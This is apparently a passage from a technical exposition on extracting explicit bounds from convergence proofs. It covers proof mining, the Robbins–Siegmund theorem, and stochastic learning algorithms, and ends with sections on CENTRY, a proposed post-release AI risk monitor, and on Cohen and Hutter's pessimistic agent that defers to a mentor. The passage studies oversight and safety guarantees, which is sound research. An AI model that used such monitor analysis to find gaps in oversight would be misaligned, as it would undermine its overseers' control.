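where a search can confirm B whenever it is true. The proof may use classical logic, arithmetic with functions of every finite type (functions of numbers, functions of such functions, and so on), a weak axiom of choice and many compactness principles. We can then extract from it a computable bound on z that does not depend on y.

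More recent theorems also cover abstract metric spaces, normed spaces and, in *Proof mining and probability theory*, probability spaces. Their guarantees depend on the form of the conclusion and on how much classical logic the proof uses.

| Form of the theorem | From a classical proof | From a largely constructive proof |
|---|---|---|
| For all x there is a y, and a computer can check y | computable bound on y | computable bound on y |
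| For all x there is a y such that for all z | computable bound on y in the challenge version | computable bound on y |

A point of an abstract space affects these bounds only through a number, such as a limit on its distance from a fixed reference point. Kohlenbach and colleagues trace this to the fact that every function a proof can build from the objects of the space has a majorant. Two systems that satisfy the same axioms and the same numerical limits therefore get the same bound, however different they are otherwise. In the example, the bound depends on f only through K, the limit on f(0).

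The interpretation also applies to a theorem's hypotheses and shows which numbers they have to supply. Edelstein's fixed point theorem concerns a map T on a compact space that brings any two different points closer together. It states that applying T repeatedly leads from any starting point to a single fixed point. "Closer" doesn't indicate how much closer, so the monotone interpretation asks for a function η (eta) such that two points more than ε apart get closer by more than η(ε). Kohlenbach and Oliva then extract a rate of convergence in three steps, where D is the largest distance between any two points:

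1. As long as T moves the current point by more than ε, the next move is shorter by more than η(ε). So all moves are shorter than ε from step κ(ε) = (D − ε)/η(ε) + 1 onwards.
2. If T moves each of two points by less than η(ε)/2, the points are at most ε apart. Otherwise T would bring them closer by more than η(ε), while their own moves can account for less than η(ε).
3. The fixed point doesn't move at all. So the current point is within ε of it from step κ(η(ε)/2) onwards.

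This is a full rate of convergence even though the theorem is classical, because the moves never get longer and the fixed point is unique.

The rate depends on the proof it is extracted from. For the sine function on the interval from 0 to 1, where the fixed point is 0, we can use η(ε) = ε³/8. With ε = 0.1, the three steps give a bound of about 33 trillion iterations. We get a much smaller bound by tracking the distance to the fixed point throughout. This distance shrinks by more than η(0.1) = 0.000125 in each iteration until it is at most 0.1, so 7,200 iterations are enough. The earlier direct estimate for the sine sequence gives a bound of 400.

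Sometimes a hypothesis has no computable rate either. Abel's theorem states that if the sum a₀ + a₁ + a₂ + … converges to s, then the power series a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … approaches s as x approaches 1 from below. Powell uses Specker sequences to show that the power series can approach s without a computable rate. In such cases, the functional interpretation turns a rate of metastability for the hypothesis into one for the conclusion. When the terms are positive, their partial sums never exceed 1, and ε = 0.1, Powell's bound involves 40 applications of a function built from g.

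### Compactness and ultraproducts

A compactness argument can also prove that the challenge version has a bound. Let g(n) = n + 10 again, and consider every f with f(0) ≤ 3. Suppose no one bound worked for every such f. Then for every N there would be a function f_N for which every version up to N loses to its rival. The values f_N(0), f_N(10), f_N(20), ... would fall at every step up to N, so they would all lie between 0 and 3.

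With only four possible values, infinitely many of these functions must agree at 0. Infinitely many of those must also agree at 10, and so on. The values on which they agree define a limit function f with f(0) > f(10) > f(20) > … without end. This is impossible for whole numbers, so a shared bound exists. But the argument uses only the fact that the descent must end, not how many steps it can take, so it doesn't produce the number 30.

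The ultraproduct, mentioned earlier as a way to build an idealised limit system, makes all these choices at once. It relies on an *ultrafilter*, which classifies every set of indices as large or small. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large, the overlap of two large sets is large, any set that contains a large set is large, and finite sets are small. An element of the ultraproduct is a sequence with one element from each original system, and two sequences count as equal if they agree on a large set of indices. A statement of first-order logic is true in the ultraproduct exactly when it is true in the original systems for a large set of indices. Proving that such an ultrafilter exists requires a form of the axiom of choice, and nobody can define one explicitly.

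Kohlenbach and colleagues describe a *uniformity principle*. If every ultraproduct of systems from a family satisfies at least one statement from a list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then there is a single N such that every system in the family satisfies one of the first N. The list can be arbitrary, even one that no algorithm can generate, so the principle alone can't provide a formula for N.

In most applications, however, the list is concrete, the systems are the models of a fixed set of axioms, and the proof uses only one property of ultraproducts, called *saturation*. Saturation means that if the conditions in every finite subset of a countable set can hold together, then all the conditions in the set can. In July 2026 Kohlenbach and colleagues proved that any such proof that can be written in their formal system yields a computable bound. Simmons and Towsner had already obtained explicit bounds in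 algebra by analysing individual proofs of this kind.

Kohlenbach and colleagues handle saturation by building on an earlier principle of Kohlenbach's, *uniform boundedness*. Roughly, if every point of a bounded space has a number n with a certain property, then one N is large enough for all the points. This is not true of all bounded spaces. For instance, let the points be the whole numbers, with a distance of 1 between any two different numbers. The space is bounded, and every point k has an n with n ≥ k, but no N is large enough for every k.

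The bounds extracted using this false principle are still correct. The extraction uses only functions that have majorants, and on a bounded space any number-valued function with a majorant is bounded. The function that sends each point k to the number k has no majorant, so this counterexample is excluded.

### Dominated convergence

The dominated convergence theorem shows how a formula can follow an existence proof. Suppose that almost every user of an AI system eventually stops experiencing failures. A special case of the theorem implies that the share of users who experience a failure on day n tends to zero. No single rate of convergence holds for all such systems, because the share of users still affected can shrink arbitrarily slowly.

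Tao proved that a rate of metastability for individual users determines one for the averages, regardless of the system or population. Avigad and colleagues then weakened the hypothesis and gave an explicit construction. They assume that for every function F there is a number M(F) such that all but a share λ′ of users each have a day m ≤ M(F) with no failures from day m to day F(m). The aim is to calculate a day by which the share of users with a failure must have been below λ at least once, where λ is slightly larger than λ′.

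The construction chooses the values F(0), F(1), F(2), ... one at a time. It makes a series of attempts at each value, each using the day that the previous attempt produced. If an attempt to choose F(m) fails, the longer window must include failures for an additional share of users larger than (λ − λ′)/2^(m+1). These shares don't overlap and can't add up to more than 1, so the number of attempts is limited, as the number of rises was for the safety score. With λ = 0.1 and λ′ = 0.05, there are at most 40 attempts for F(0), 80 for each choice of F(1) and 160 for each choice of F(2).

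The process ends if M is continuous, which means that M(F) depends on only finitely many values of F. Eventually the values chosen so far determine M(F). This type of calculation is called *bar recursion*. If M isn't continuous, a continuous replacement exists, but in general no algorithm can compute it.

Dueñez and Iovino had used model theory to prove a weaker result, which assumed one rate of metastability for every user. The July 2026 work derives the full theorem from the uniformity principle. The main difficulty was expressing "for all but a small share of users" in *positive bounded logic*, a logic for spaces with distances. Kohlenbach and colleagues solved this with the outer measure, a device from Neri and colleagues that assigns a size even to sets with no defined probability. Their extraction theorem also explains why Avigad and colleagues could find an explicit bound.

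### Where extraction fails

Often the proof is fine but a hypothesis lacks a number. Many proofs about learning and optimisation algorithms assume that the step sizes α₀, α₁, α₂, … add up to infinity. Neri and Powell study errors μₙ that satisfy inequalities such as

μₙ₊₁ ≤ μₙ − αₙψ(μₙ)

where ψ is positive for positive errors and never decreases. Suppose the error starts at 1 or less, and ψ(ε) = 0.1 for the tolerance ε. As long as the error is above ε, it falls by at least 0.1 times the step size, so it must reach ε by the time the step sizes add up to 10. With a constant step size of 0.1, this takes 100 steps. With step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, it takes 12,367. Both sums are infinite, so the hypothesis as usually stated can't distinguish between them. The user has to supply a function that shows how fast the sum grows.

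A proof may also use a harmless-looking axiom that the extraction theorems exclude, such as the axiom that if x = y, then f(x) = f(y) for any function f. The monotone interpretation of this axiom requires a modulus of continuity, which specifies how close x and y have to be for f(x) and f(y) to be within ε of each other. A discontinuous function has no such modulus, so many extraction theorems let a proof replace f(x) by f(y) only after proving that x = y, not merely assuming it. Kohlenbach and colleagues find that this restricted rule is usually enough.

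Infinite unions of events can cause a similar problem. *An approximate zero-one law via the Dialectica interpretation* (Powell and Wan, 2025) analyses a theorem by which certain events must have probability 0 or 1. To reach the challenge version, Powell and Wan had to replace probabilities of infinite unions with limits of probabilities of finite unions. No general theorem at the time guaranteed a simple bound after such a step, but they obtained one because the original proof works without the strong principles involved. Neri and colleagues have since shown that uniform boundedness can replace such principles in a large class of proofs.

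Finally, the proof may be too informal. If a proof only cites a theorem such as Doob's, as the guardrail proof did, we have to analyse the cited theorem's proof or find a quantitative replacement for the theorem. A phrase such as "choose N large enough" can hide what N depends on. Kohlenbach and Oliva point out that a computer could in principle extract the bound from a fully formalised proof. They found full formalisation too laborious, so they formalised only the relevant parts and extracted the bound by hand.

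A machine-checked proof does not remove all of this work. The proof assistant Lean, for example, accepts classical proofs that a number exists even when it cannot compute the number. Neri and Powell have begun a Lean library of definitions and lemmas for proof mining, starting with inequalities like the one above. An automatically extracted program may also be needlessly complicated. Miquel replaced a short handwritten program for the minimum principle with one extracted from a formal proof. The extracted program behaved the same way but was much longer and less efficient, mainly because it also carried out the arithmetic reasoning behind the induction.

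## Bounds for convergence with probability one

Learning algorithms work on random data, so their convergence theorems usually guarantee convergence only almost surely. Many of the proofs rely on a theorem that Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund published in 1971, about quantities that decrease on average except for errors whose sum is finite. The theorem gives no threshold, and neither do the proofs that cite it. An explicit bound for this theorem can therefore supply the missing bounds in many of those proofs.

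### The Robbins–Siegmund theorem

Let Xₙ ≥ 0 be a random quantity that should settle down, such as the squared distance between an algorithm's answer after n steps and the correct one. The theorem assumes that at every step

E[Xₙ₊₁ | history] ≤ (1 + Aₙ)Xₙ − Bₙ + Cₙ

The left side is the expected next value, given everything that has happened so far. The other terms are nonnegative and may also be random, but the history up to step n determines them:

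- Bₙ is the progress that the step makes on average.
- Aₙ is an error in proportion to Xₙ.
- Cₙ is an error of any other kind.

If the Aₙ and the Cₙ almost surely have finite sums, then almost surely Xₙ converges to a finite limit and the Bₙ have a finite sum too.

*Stochastic gradient descent*, the standard way to train a machine-learning model, repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters against a noisy estimate of the slope of its error. In the simplest case there is one parameter x, its best value is 0, the true slope is x, and the noise has mean 0 and variance 1. With step size h, the method replaces x by x − h(x + noise). The expected new value of x² is

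(1 − h)²x² + h² = (1 + h²)x² − 2hx² + h²

so A = h², B = 2hx² and C = h². With step sizes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the squares h² have a finite sum, and the theorem applies. It follows that x² converges and that the terms 2hx² have a finite sum. But the step sizes themselves add up to infinity, so x² can't converge to anything above 0.

*Q-learning* estimates how much reward an agent can expect after each action in each state. Its tabular version stores a separate estimate for each state-action pair. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2026) includes it in a class of algorithms that researchers can analyse with the theorem.

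### Why the theorem has no general rate

A rate of convergence for a random process maps a tolerance ε and a failure probability λ to a step N after which the process moves by ε or more with probability below λ.

If Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ are all zero, Xₙ is a nonnegative supermartingale, and the Robbins–Siegmund theorem becomes Doob's theorem that such processes converge. They can converge arbitrarily slowly. Suppose Xₙ stays at 1 until step T, when a fair coin flip either doubles it or reduces it to 0, and it stays constant afterwards. Its expected value is always 1, so it satisfies the assumptions for any T. Xₙ always changes by 1 at step T, so any N before T fails with certainty. Since T can be arbitrarily large, no single N works for all such processes.

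The process's code is not generally enough to compute a rate of convergence either. Neri, Pischke and Powell (2025) point out in *An Abstract Effective Convergence Theorem for Stochastic Processes* that supermartingales include bounded monotone sequences with no randomness, and some of these, such as Specker sequences, are computable but have no computable rate of convergence.

### One stable window for all runs, or one for each

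Without a rate of convergence, we can still look for a rate of metastability, but for random processes there are two kinds. Suppose a company runs 10,000 independent copies of an AI system and wants a window of 100 steps in which a score changes by less than ε.

- A *uniform* bound limits the wait for a window in which less than a share λ of copies can be expected to change by ε or more. The window is the same for all copies.
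- A *pointwise* bound limits the wait for each copy separately. All but a share λ of copies can be expected to have had a stable window by then, but not necessarily the same one.

The pointwise and uniform waits can differ greatly. Suppose every copy makes one jump, in a window chosen at random from the first 100. Each copy is then stable in at least one of the first two windows, so the pointwise wait is at most two windows. But about 1 per cent of copies jump in each of the first 100 windows, so for λ = 0.01 the uniform wait lasts until the 101st window.

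Every uniform bound is also a pointwise bound. Turning a pointwise bound into a uniform one takes more work, but it is easy if we can bound the average number of fluctuations. Neri and Powell (2024), in *A Quantitative Robbins-Siegmund Theorem*, use the fact that a process with J fluctuations on average has a uniform bound of about J/λ windows. This follows from the same argument as for the errors in Solomonoff prediction.

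Uniform and pointwise metastability come from doing the same two operations in different orders. Almost sure convergence means that, with probability one, for every ε there is an n after which no movement of ε occurs. Here "there is an n" is inside the probability, so n may differ between runs. To move it outside, we consider the event that a movement of ε occurs after step n. This event shrinks as n grows, and the only runs that stay in it for every n are those that fail to converge, which have probability zero. So for every λ > 0, there is an n for which the event has probability below λ. Taking the challenge version of this statement gives uniform metastability, while taking the challenge version within each run first and then moving n outside gives pointwise metastability.

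Moving n outside in this way proves that n exists but does not give its size. The extraction theorems for probability show when a bound on n can be obtained from a proof. Neri and Pischke proved the first general ones in 2024, and the work on infinite unions of events described earlier extended them in April 2026. Like other extracted bounds, the bounds from these theorems depend on the probability distribution only through the numbers given in the assumptions.

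For the assumption that a random sum is almost surely finite, we need a function σ such that the sum reaches σ(λ) with probability below λ. For the assumption that a random quantity has a finite average, we need to know how rare an event must be to contribute less than ε to that average.

The supermartingale condition covers infinitely many future steps, which nobody can check in practice, but it also has a finite version. Neri, Pischke and Powell (2026), in *Generalized Fluctuation Bounds for Stochastic Algorithms in the Presence of Compactness*, require only that at each of the first N steps the expected rise is at most a small ε, except with a small probability. They report that the extraction theorems guarantee such versions for large classes of supermartingale theorems.

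### A bound without further assumptions

Neri and Powell derive a uniform rate of metastability for the whole Robbins–Siegmund theorem. They begin with a nonnegative supermartingale, which in our example starts at 1, and we want a window in which it moves by 0.1 or more with probability below 1 per cent.

1. By Ville's inequality, the process ever reaches 200 with probability at most 0.5 per cent.
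2. Cut the range from 0 to 200 into strips 0.025 wide and add one more on top, which makes 8,001. If the process moves by 0.1 within a window, it gets at least 0.05 away from its value at the start of the window, so it crosses at least one whole strip.
3. Someone who always bought at the top of a strip and sold at the bottom would lose 0.025 on each downward crossing. By an argument of Doob's, the expected loss from these crossings is at most the starting value of 1. So each strip has at most 40 downward crossings on average, and at most 81 crossings in both directions.
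4. The expected number of windows that start below 200 and contain a movement of 0.1 is therefore at most 8,001 × 81, or about 650,000. If the probability of this were 0.5 per cent or more in each window, there could be only about 130 million windows.

For a starting value below K, where K > 1, the simplified formula gives 200(K/(λε))² windows, which is about 200 million here. With windows of 100 steps, the wait could be 20 billion steps. The safety score needed at most ten windows because it could only rise, up to a maximum of 1, whereas a supermartingale can rise and fall repeatedly and has no fixed upper limit.

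To include the errors, Neri and Powell follow the standard proof of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem. They divide Xₙ by the product of the factors 1 + Aᵢ up to that point and subtract the accumulated errors, which leaves a supermartingale. The resulting number of windows is a constant times

(ρ · (K + σ) / (λε))²

where ρ limits the product of all the factors 1 + Aₙ and σ limits the sum of all the Cₙ, each except with a small probability. The formula thus needs to know how large the errors can be in total, but not when they occur.

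The same analysis limits the total progress, the sum of the Bₙ, and this can tell a user how long an algorithm takes to find an approximate solution. Suppose that the step size is a constant u, and that whenever Xₙ is at least ε, the progress Bₙ is at least u · δ(ε). An algorithm that stayed away from the solution for too long would then make more progress than the limit allows. Neri and Powell conclude that with probability above 1 − λ, Xₖ falls below ε at some step

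k ≤ d / (λ · δ(ε))

where d depends only on the step size, the starting value and the limits on the errors. Halving the failure probability doubles the number of steps. The algorithm may move away from the solution again afterwards, so a user has to be able to recognise a good answer and stop there.

### Full rates when there is one solution

In many applications the algorithm has a single correct answer and its progress depends on how far away it is. Neri and colleagues show that a full rate of convergence then exists, provided we have three pieces of information:

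- how quickly the remaining errors shrink, in the form of a step after which their expected sum is below any given amount
- how quickly the step sizes add up
- how small the average progress, apart from the step size, must be before the average distance from the solution is below ε

To get the rate, we first wait until the remaining errors are small, and then until the step sizes have added up to enough to guarantee that the expected distance was small at least once. From that time on, the distance plus the expected future errors is close to a supermartingale with a small expectation, so Ville's inequality bounds the probability that it ever becomes large again.

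If the progress is at least proportional to the distance and the errors shrink like 1/n², they get a faster rate. In the example of stochastic gradient descent, with x = 1 at the start and step sizes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their formulas give

E[xₙ²] ≤ 2/(n + 2)

and a probability of at most 7.4/(ε(n + 2)) that x² is ever ε or more from step n onwards. So after about 7,400 steps, x² stays below 0.1 for good with probability at least 99 per cent. The exact average of xₙ² is 1/(n + 1), so the first of these bounds is at most twice the true value.

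### Several solutions

If a problem has many solutions, they may form the flat floor of a valley in the error. An algorithm can move closer to every one of these solutions on average, up to small errors, and still drift along the valley for a long time. If the space is compact, the algorithm almost surely converges to some solution, but in general there is no computable rate of convergence.

Neri and colleagues derive a pointwise rate of metastability for this situation. They apply it to an algorithm that uses a randomly chosen map at each step to look for a point that every map in a family leaves unchanged. They expect the intricate general formula to simplify in easy cases. In other cases, it is mainly useful for showing which properties of the algorithm and the space the rate depends on.

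An intermediate result is a fluctuation bound for supermartingales, including ones that satisfy a sufficiently accurate finite version of the condition. With probability above 1 − λ, a process with starting value below K makes fewer than about

2,048(K + 1)²/(λ²ε²)

movements of ε or more. With a starting value of 1, λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is about 8.2 billion. The number is explicit and doesn't depend on how long the process runs, but it is too large to be much help in planning.

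### Errors with an infinite sum

When a problem has too many states for a table, *linear Q-learning* estimates each reward as a weighted sum of features. This version can diverge. With suitable exploration and step sizes its weights stay bounded, but its errors shrink only in proportion to the step size Tₙ, not to its square. Liu and colleagues study such processes in the form

E[Xₙ₊₁ | history] ≤ (1 − αTₙ)Xₙ + ξTₙ

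where α and ξ are positive constants, the step sizes have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite one. The errors ξTₙ then add up to infinity, so the Robbins–Siegmund theorem doesn't apply directly.

Without randomness, Xₙ would approach the interval from 0 to ξ/α, but with randomness it may not stay bounded. In a counterexample from Liu and colleagues, the process jumps at step n by (n + 1)^(1/4) with probability 1/(n + 1). The expected jump at step n shrinks as n grows, but the process almost surely jumps infinitely often, by larger and larger amounts. To exclude this, they assume that a single step changes Xₙ by at most a constant times Tₙ(Xₙ + 1), which linear Q-learning satisfies. Xₙ then almost surely approaches the interval.

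This gave the first convergence rates for linear Q-learning, all of them towards a bounded set rather than a single answer. If Tₙ = 1/(n + 2) and α is at least ½, for example, n^0.49 times the distance from the interval almost surely tends to 0. The distance is therefore eventually below 1/n^0.49, but the theorem doesn't give a step from which that holds, so it describes the speed of convergence without providing an explicit bound. Liu and colleagues also prove bounds that hold with high probability at finite times, and these are the ones to use when a number is needed.

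### A safety guarantee from November 2026

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, use the Robbins–Siegmund theorem to prove a safety guarantee. CENTRY is a proposed system for monitoring an AI after its release. It rates the risk from the AI's data, hardware and models on a scale from 0 to 1, and intervenes to keep each rating within a budget. Let Vₜ be the sum of the squares of the amounts by which the three ratings exceed their budgets at step t. The guarantee assumes that the interventions work on average:

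E[Vₜ₊₁ | history] ≤ (1 − α)Vₜ + εₜ

where α is between 0 and 1 and the errors εₜ have a finite expected sum. This is the Robbins–Siegmund condition with A = 0, B = αV and C = ε. So V converges and the terms αVₜ have a finite sum, which is possible only if V tends to 0. Banerjee and Raju call this "almost-sure asymptotic safety".

They point out that violations need not ever stop. For example, if one rating exceeds its budget by 1/t at every step t, then Vₜ = 1/t². This satisfies the assumption with α = 0.1 and εₜ = 0.1/t², but the violations never stop. V also measures ratings, not actual harm. In another of their theorems, the probability that the true risk exceeds its budget is at most the probability that the rating exceeds the budget plus the probability that the rating is within budget while the true risk is not.

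The finite sum is a strong assumption. Banerjee and Raju note that it doesn't follow even if CENTRY's predictions become perfect in the limit. Suppose α = 0.1 and εₜ = 0.01/t, which tends to 0 but has an infinite sum. V could then jump by 0.1 with probability 0.1/t at step t, independently of the past. Its average tends to 0, but it almost surely reaches 0.1 infinitely often.

### Calculating the threshold

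Now let α = 0.1, V₁ = 1 and εₜ = 0.01/t². From which step is the chance that V ever reaches 0.1 again below 1 per cent? (If only one rating is over budget, V = 0.1 means that it is over by about 0.32.)

As in the proof by Neri and colleagues, we add all the errors still to come:

Uₜ = Vₜ + εₜ + εₜ₊₁ + εₜ₊₂ + …

The expected value of Uₜ₊₁ is at most 0.9Vₜ + εₜ + εₜ₊₁ + …, which is no more than Uₜ, so U is a supermartingale. It is also never below V. By Ville's inequality, the probability that V reaches 0.1 at any time from step t onwards is at most E[Uₜ]/0.1. At step 70, E[Uₜ] is at most the sum of three parts:

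- 0.9⁶⁹, or about 0.00070, is what remains of the starting value.
- About 0.00005 remains of the errors from the first 69 steps.
- About 0.00014 is the sum of all the errors still to come.

The total is 0.00089, so the probability is at most 0.89 per cent. The bound first falls below 1 per cent at step 69. The general theorem for problems with one solution gives about 20,000 steps instead of 69, because it uses only the total progress and doesn't take into account that V shrinks by a tenth at every step.

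The answer depends heavily on how the errors are spread over time. The table compares errors of 0.01/t², which sum to about 0.016, with errors that have a similar sum, about 0.021, but accumulate much more slowly.

| Chance that V reaches 0.1 again | Step needed with errors 0.01/t² | Step needed with errors 0.01/((t + 1) ln²(t + 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | about 22,000 |
| 0.1% | about 120 | about 3 × 10⁴³ |
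| 0.01% | about 1,000 | about 2 × 10⁴³⁴ |

The starting value soon stops mattering, and the step then depends on the remaining errors. The errors after step t add up to about 0.01/t in the first case and 0.01/ln t in the second.

If we know only that the errors have a finite sum, we can't name any step. For every N, a system whose only error is 0.1, at some step after N, satisfies this assumption, and that error raises V to 0.1 with certainty.

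Knowing a bound on the sum of the errors helps only partly if their timing is unknown. Suppose the sum is at most 0.0164. All the errors could fall at one late step, where V might jump by 0.1 with a probability of 16.4 per cent, so there is no step after which the chance of V reaching 0.1 again is below 1 per cent for every such system. But E[Uₜ] is at most 0.9^(t−1) + 0.0164 whatever the timing, so the chance is below 17 per cent from step 73 onwards.

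We can also prove that at some step between 70 and 241, the chance that V is 0.1 or more is below 1 per cent. From step 70 onwards, the expected values of V add up to at most 10(0.9⁶⁹ + 0.0164), or about 0.171. They can't all be 0.001 or more for 172 steps, so at least one of them is below 0.001, which gives the 1 per cent bound at that step. We can't tell which step it is, because all the errors might fall just before any step we choose.

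An operator who needs a guarantee only for a fixed period does not need convergence. Banerjee and Raju show that all three risks stay within budget for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ if CENTRY keeps each estimated violation probability, plus the most it could be too low by, at or below δ/(3T). For 1,000 steps and δ = 0.01, this limit is about 3.3 in a million, so the estimates would have to be accurate to within a few parts in a million.

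## Thresholds that contain an unknown quantity: the pessimistic agent

The calculation for CENTRY used only numbers that a user could supply, such as α and the sizes of the errors. Some other theorems also give a formula for the threshold, but the formula contains a number that depends on the true state of the world. Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove such a theorem in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. They show that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not cause a disaster of a kind that has never happened before. The threshold is how pessimistic the agent must be, and their proof gives a formula for it.

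### An agent that plans for the worst

The agent has a countable list of *world-models*, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history. It starts with a prior weight for each model and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At every step it ranks the models by current weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. A plan's *pessimistic value* is its lowest expected future reward under any of these top models, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest pessimistic value.

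For example, let β = 0.95, and suppose models A, B, C and D have weights 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. A and B have a combined weight of only 0.90, so the agent also includes C but ignores D. A plan that earns 0.9 under A and B but nothing under C has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent prefers a plan that earns 0.4 under all three.

Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human, who can choose an action for it. To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if that reward exceeds its own best pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin. It also defers whenever every plan has a pessimistic value of 0.

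### Why enough pessimism prevents new disasters

Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the agent shutting down a power grid. Theorem 11 bounds the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own choice. The proof uses an imaginary world-model:

1. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be a model that behaves exactly like μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Both must be on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by listing every model that runs within certain limits on time and memory, and by requiring that a computer can recognise E within similar limits.
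2. Until E happens, μ and μ_E give the same probabilities to everything the agent sees. So the ratio of their weights stays constant.
3. The weight of μ can fall through bad luck, but its inverse is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the weight ever falls to a fraction δ of its starting value with probability at most δ. Let w be the prior weight of μ_E. By step 2, the weight of μ_E stays above δw until E happens, with probability at least 1 − δ.
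4. The models that the agent ignores hold less than 1 − β of its belief. If 1 − β is at most δw, the weight of μ_E is too large for the agent to ignore.
5. Under μ_E, an action that triggers E earns nothing from then on, so its pessimistic value is 0. The agent chooses a plan with a positive pessimistic value if there is one and defers to the mentor otherwise.

So the agent avoids causing E with probability at least 1 − δ if

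1 − β ≤ δ · w

The developer doesn't have to define E or even think of it. The same β works for every event whose model has a prior weight of at least w. The failure probabilities don't add up across these events, because the guarantee can fail only through the fall in step 3, which is the same for all of them. The theorem doesn't cover cases where the mentor causes E, or repeats of E after it has first happened.

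Suppose the prior on a model halves with every bit of its description. If μ_E takes 1,000 bits to describe, then w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and for δ = 0.01 the condition requires 1 − β to be about 10⁻³⁰³ or less.

Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first and then treating the agent's updated beliefs as its prior. If the data from this period raise the agent's belief in μ to one half, and E takes 50 bits to describe, then w = 2⁻⁵¹, and 1 − β can be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. More data would hardly help, because nothing that happens before E can distinguish μ from μ_E, so the factor of 2⁻⁵⁰ remains. Fifty bits is also optimistic, since it is only enough for six characters of plain text.

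### Why nobody can calculate w

To calculate w, we would have to know exactly how the world works, and the agent is supposed to learn that.

The prior may depend on the length of a model's shortest description, as in Solomonoff prediction, and no algorithm can compute that length for every model. As with the error bound for that method, any description of the true environment would be enough, because a longer one gives a lower w, which only makes the agent more cautious. But nobody has such a description, even a needlessly long one.

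The choice of programming language also affects w. If one language needs 100 more bits than another to describe μ_E, then w is 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that there are no clear criteria for choosing a language.

The length of the period of mentor-led actions is also unknown. Cohen and colleagues discuss the equivalent problem for an agent that learns to imitate someone. If models holding half of the agent's belief confidently predict the wrong thing at each step, the true model's weight doubles each time and rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to one half in about 1,000 steps. If instead a million equally weighted rivals each disagree with the true model at only one step, and each at a different step, the true model's weight takes half a million steps to double once.

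Even the agent's current beliefs are hard to calculate. Updating them requires dividing by an infinite sum, so Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates it. The algorithm goes through the models in order of prior weight until the remaining models have a total weight of less than about 1 − β. With 1 − β = 10⁻³⁰³ and a prior based on program length, it would have to check nearly every program of up to about 1,000 bits, which no computer could do.

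### Safe at every step, useful in the limit

The safety result holds from the first step. An agent that always defers to its mentor would satisfy it too, so Cohen and Hutter also prove that their agent becomes useful. Almost surely, the value of its own plan eventually comes close to that of the mentor's policy or exceeds it, and the probability of deferring tends to 0. These results hold for every β below 1, but neither includes a convergence rate.

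Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but the only ones they knew of for agents in general environments were on errors in predicting the results of the agent's own policy. They explain that bounds on lost reward are impossible in such environments because of *traps*, mistakes from which an agent cannot recover. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward. An agent that has to choose without any information can't guarantee a good result, and learning afterwards can't undo a bad choice.

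Requiring optimal behaviour in the limit doesn't solve this, because an agent in a trap meets the requirement by making the best of its situation. The requirement can even be dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are certain to become optimal in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so unless the environment offers close to the maximum reward forever, the agent almost surely ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could no longer destroy itself.

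A mentor who knows the way round the traps removes this danger, but the pessimistic agent may still take extremely long to become useful. Theorem 11 itself shows this. Let E be the event that step 1,000 arrives. Nobody can prevent it, so the agent can avoid causing it only by letting the mentor act at that step. (In terms of the proof, μ_E gives zero reward from step 1,000 onwards whatever the agent does, so every plan has a pessimistic value of 0.)

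The same argument applies to every step whose number can be described in at most 50 bits. If describing the number t takes about 2 log₂ t bits, this includes the first 2²⁵ steps, or about 34 million. With probability at least 99 per cent, the agent with 1 − β = 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ leaves all of them to the mentor. The agent with 1 − β = 10⁻³⁰³ does much worse, because once data have raised its belief in the truth to one half, it takes seriously any event that can be described in up to about 1,000 bits, and so keeps deferring until roughly step 10¹⁵⁰. Setting β after the mentor-led period is therefore much better than setting it before.

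The usefulness result also fails the halting test for a broad class of models, even in an environment that we know completely. Suppose that for every program the list contains a model that runs the program alongside the true environment, one step at a time, and gives zero reward forever once the program halts. For program i, let E be the event that program i halts at the current step. Because we know the environment, we can calculate a lower bound on w and choose a β such that, if program i halts at step n, the agent defers at step n with probability at least 99 per cent. There is a step after which the probability of deferring stays below one half, but no algorithm can compute such a step from β. If one could, we could learn whether program i ever halts by running it only until that step.

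### Finite bounds for an imitator

In online imitation learning, an agent learns to act like a demonstrator while already doing the job. Cohen and colleagues obtained finite bounds for this problem in 2021. Their imitator keeps a list of demonstrator models instead of world-models. It considers every model whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It takes each action on its own with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

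By the same argument as in step 3, the true demonstrator always stays among the models the imitator takes seriously, with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is now the prior weight of the true demonstrator. A failure probability of at most δ therefore requires α ≤ δw. The imitator also has a bound on how often it asks. If qₜ is the probability of asking at step t and there are A possible actions, then

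E[q₁³ + q₂³ + q₃³ + …] ≤ A(24/w + 12)/α³

This bound limits a total over all time and, like the error bound for Solomonoff prediction, doesn't show when the questions come. It also contains w, and with α = δw it grows as 1/w⁴. For w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, δ = 0.01 and 17 actions, it is about 5 × 10¹²¹². Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better rate is possible, and they have no general advice on how to estimate w.

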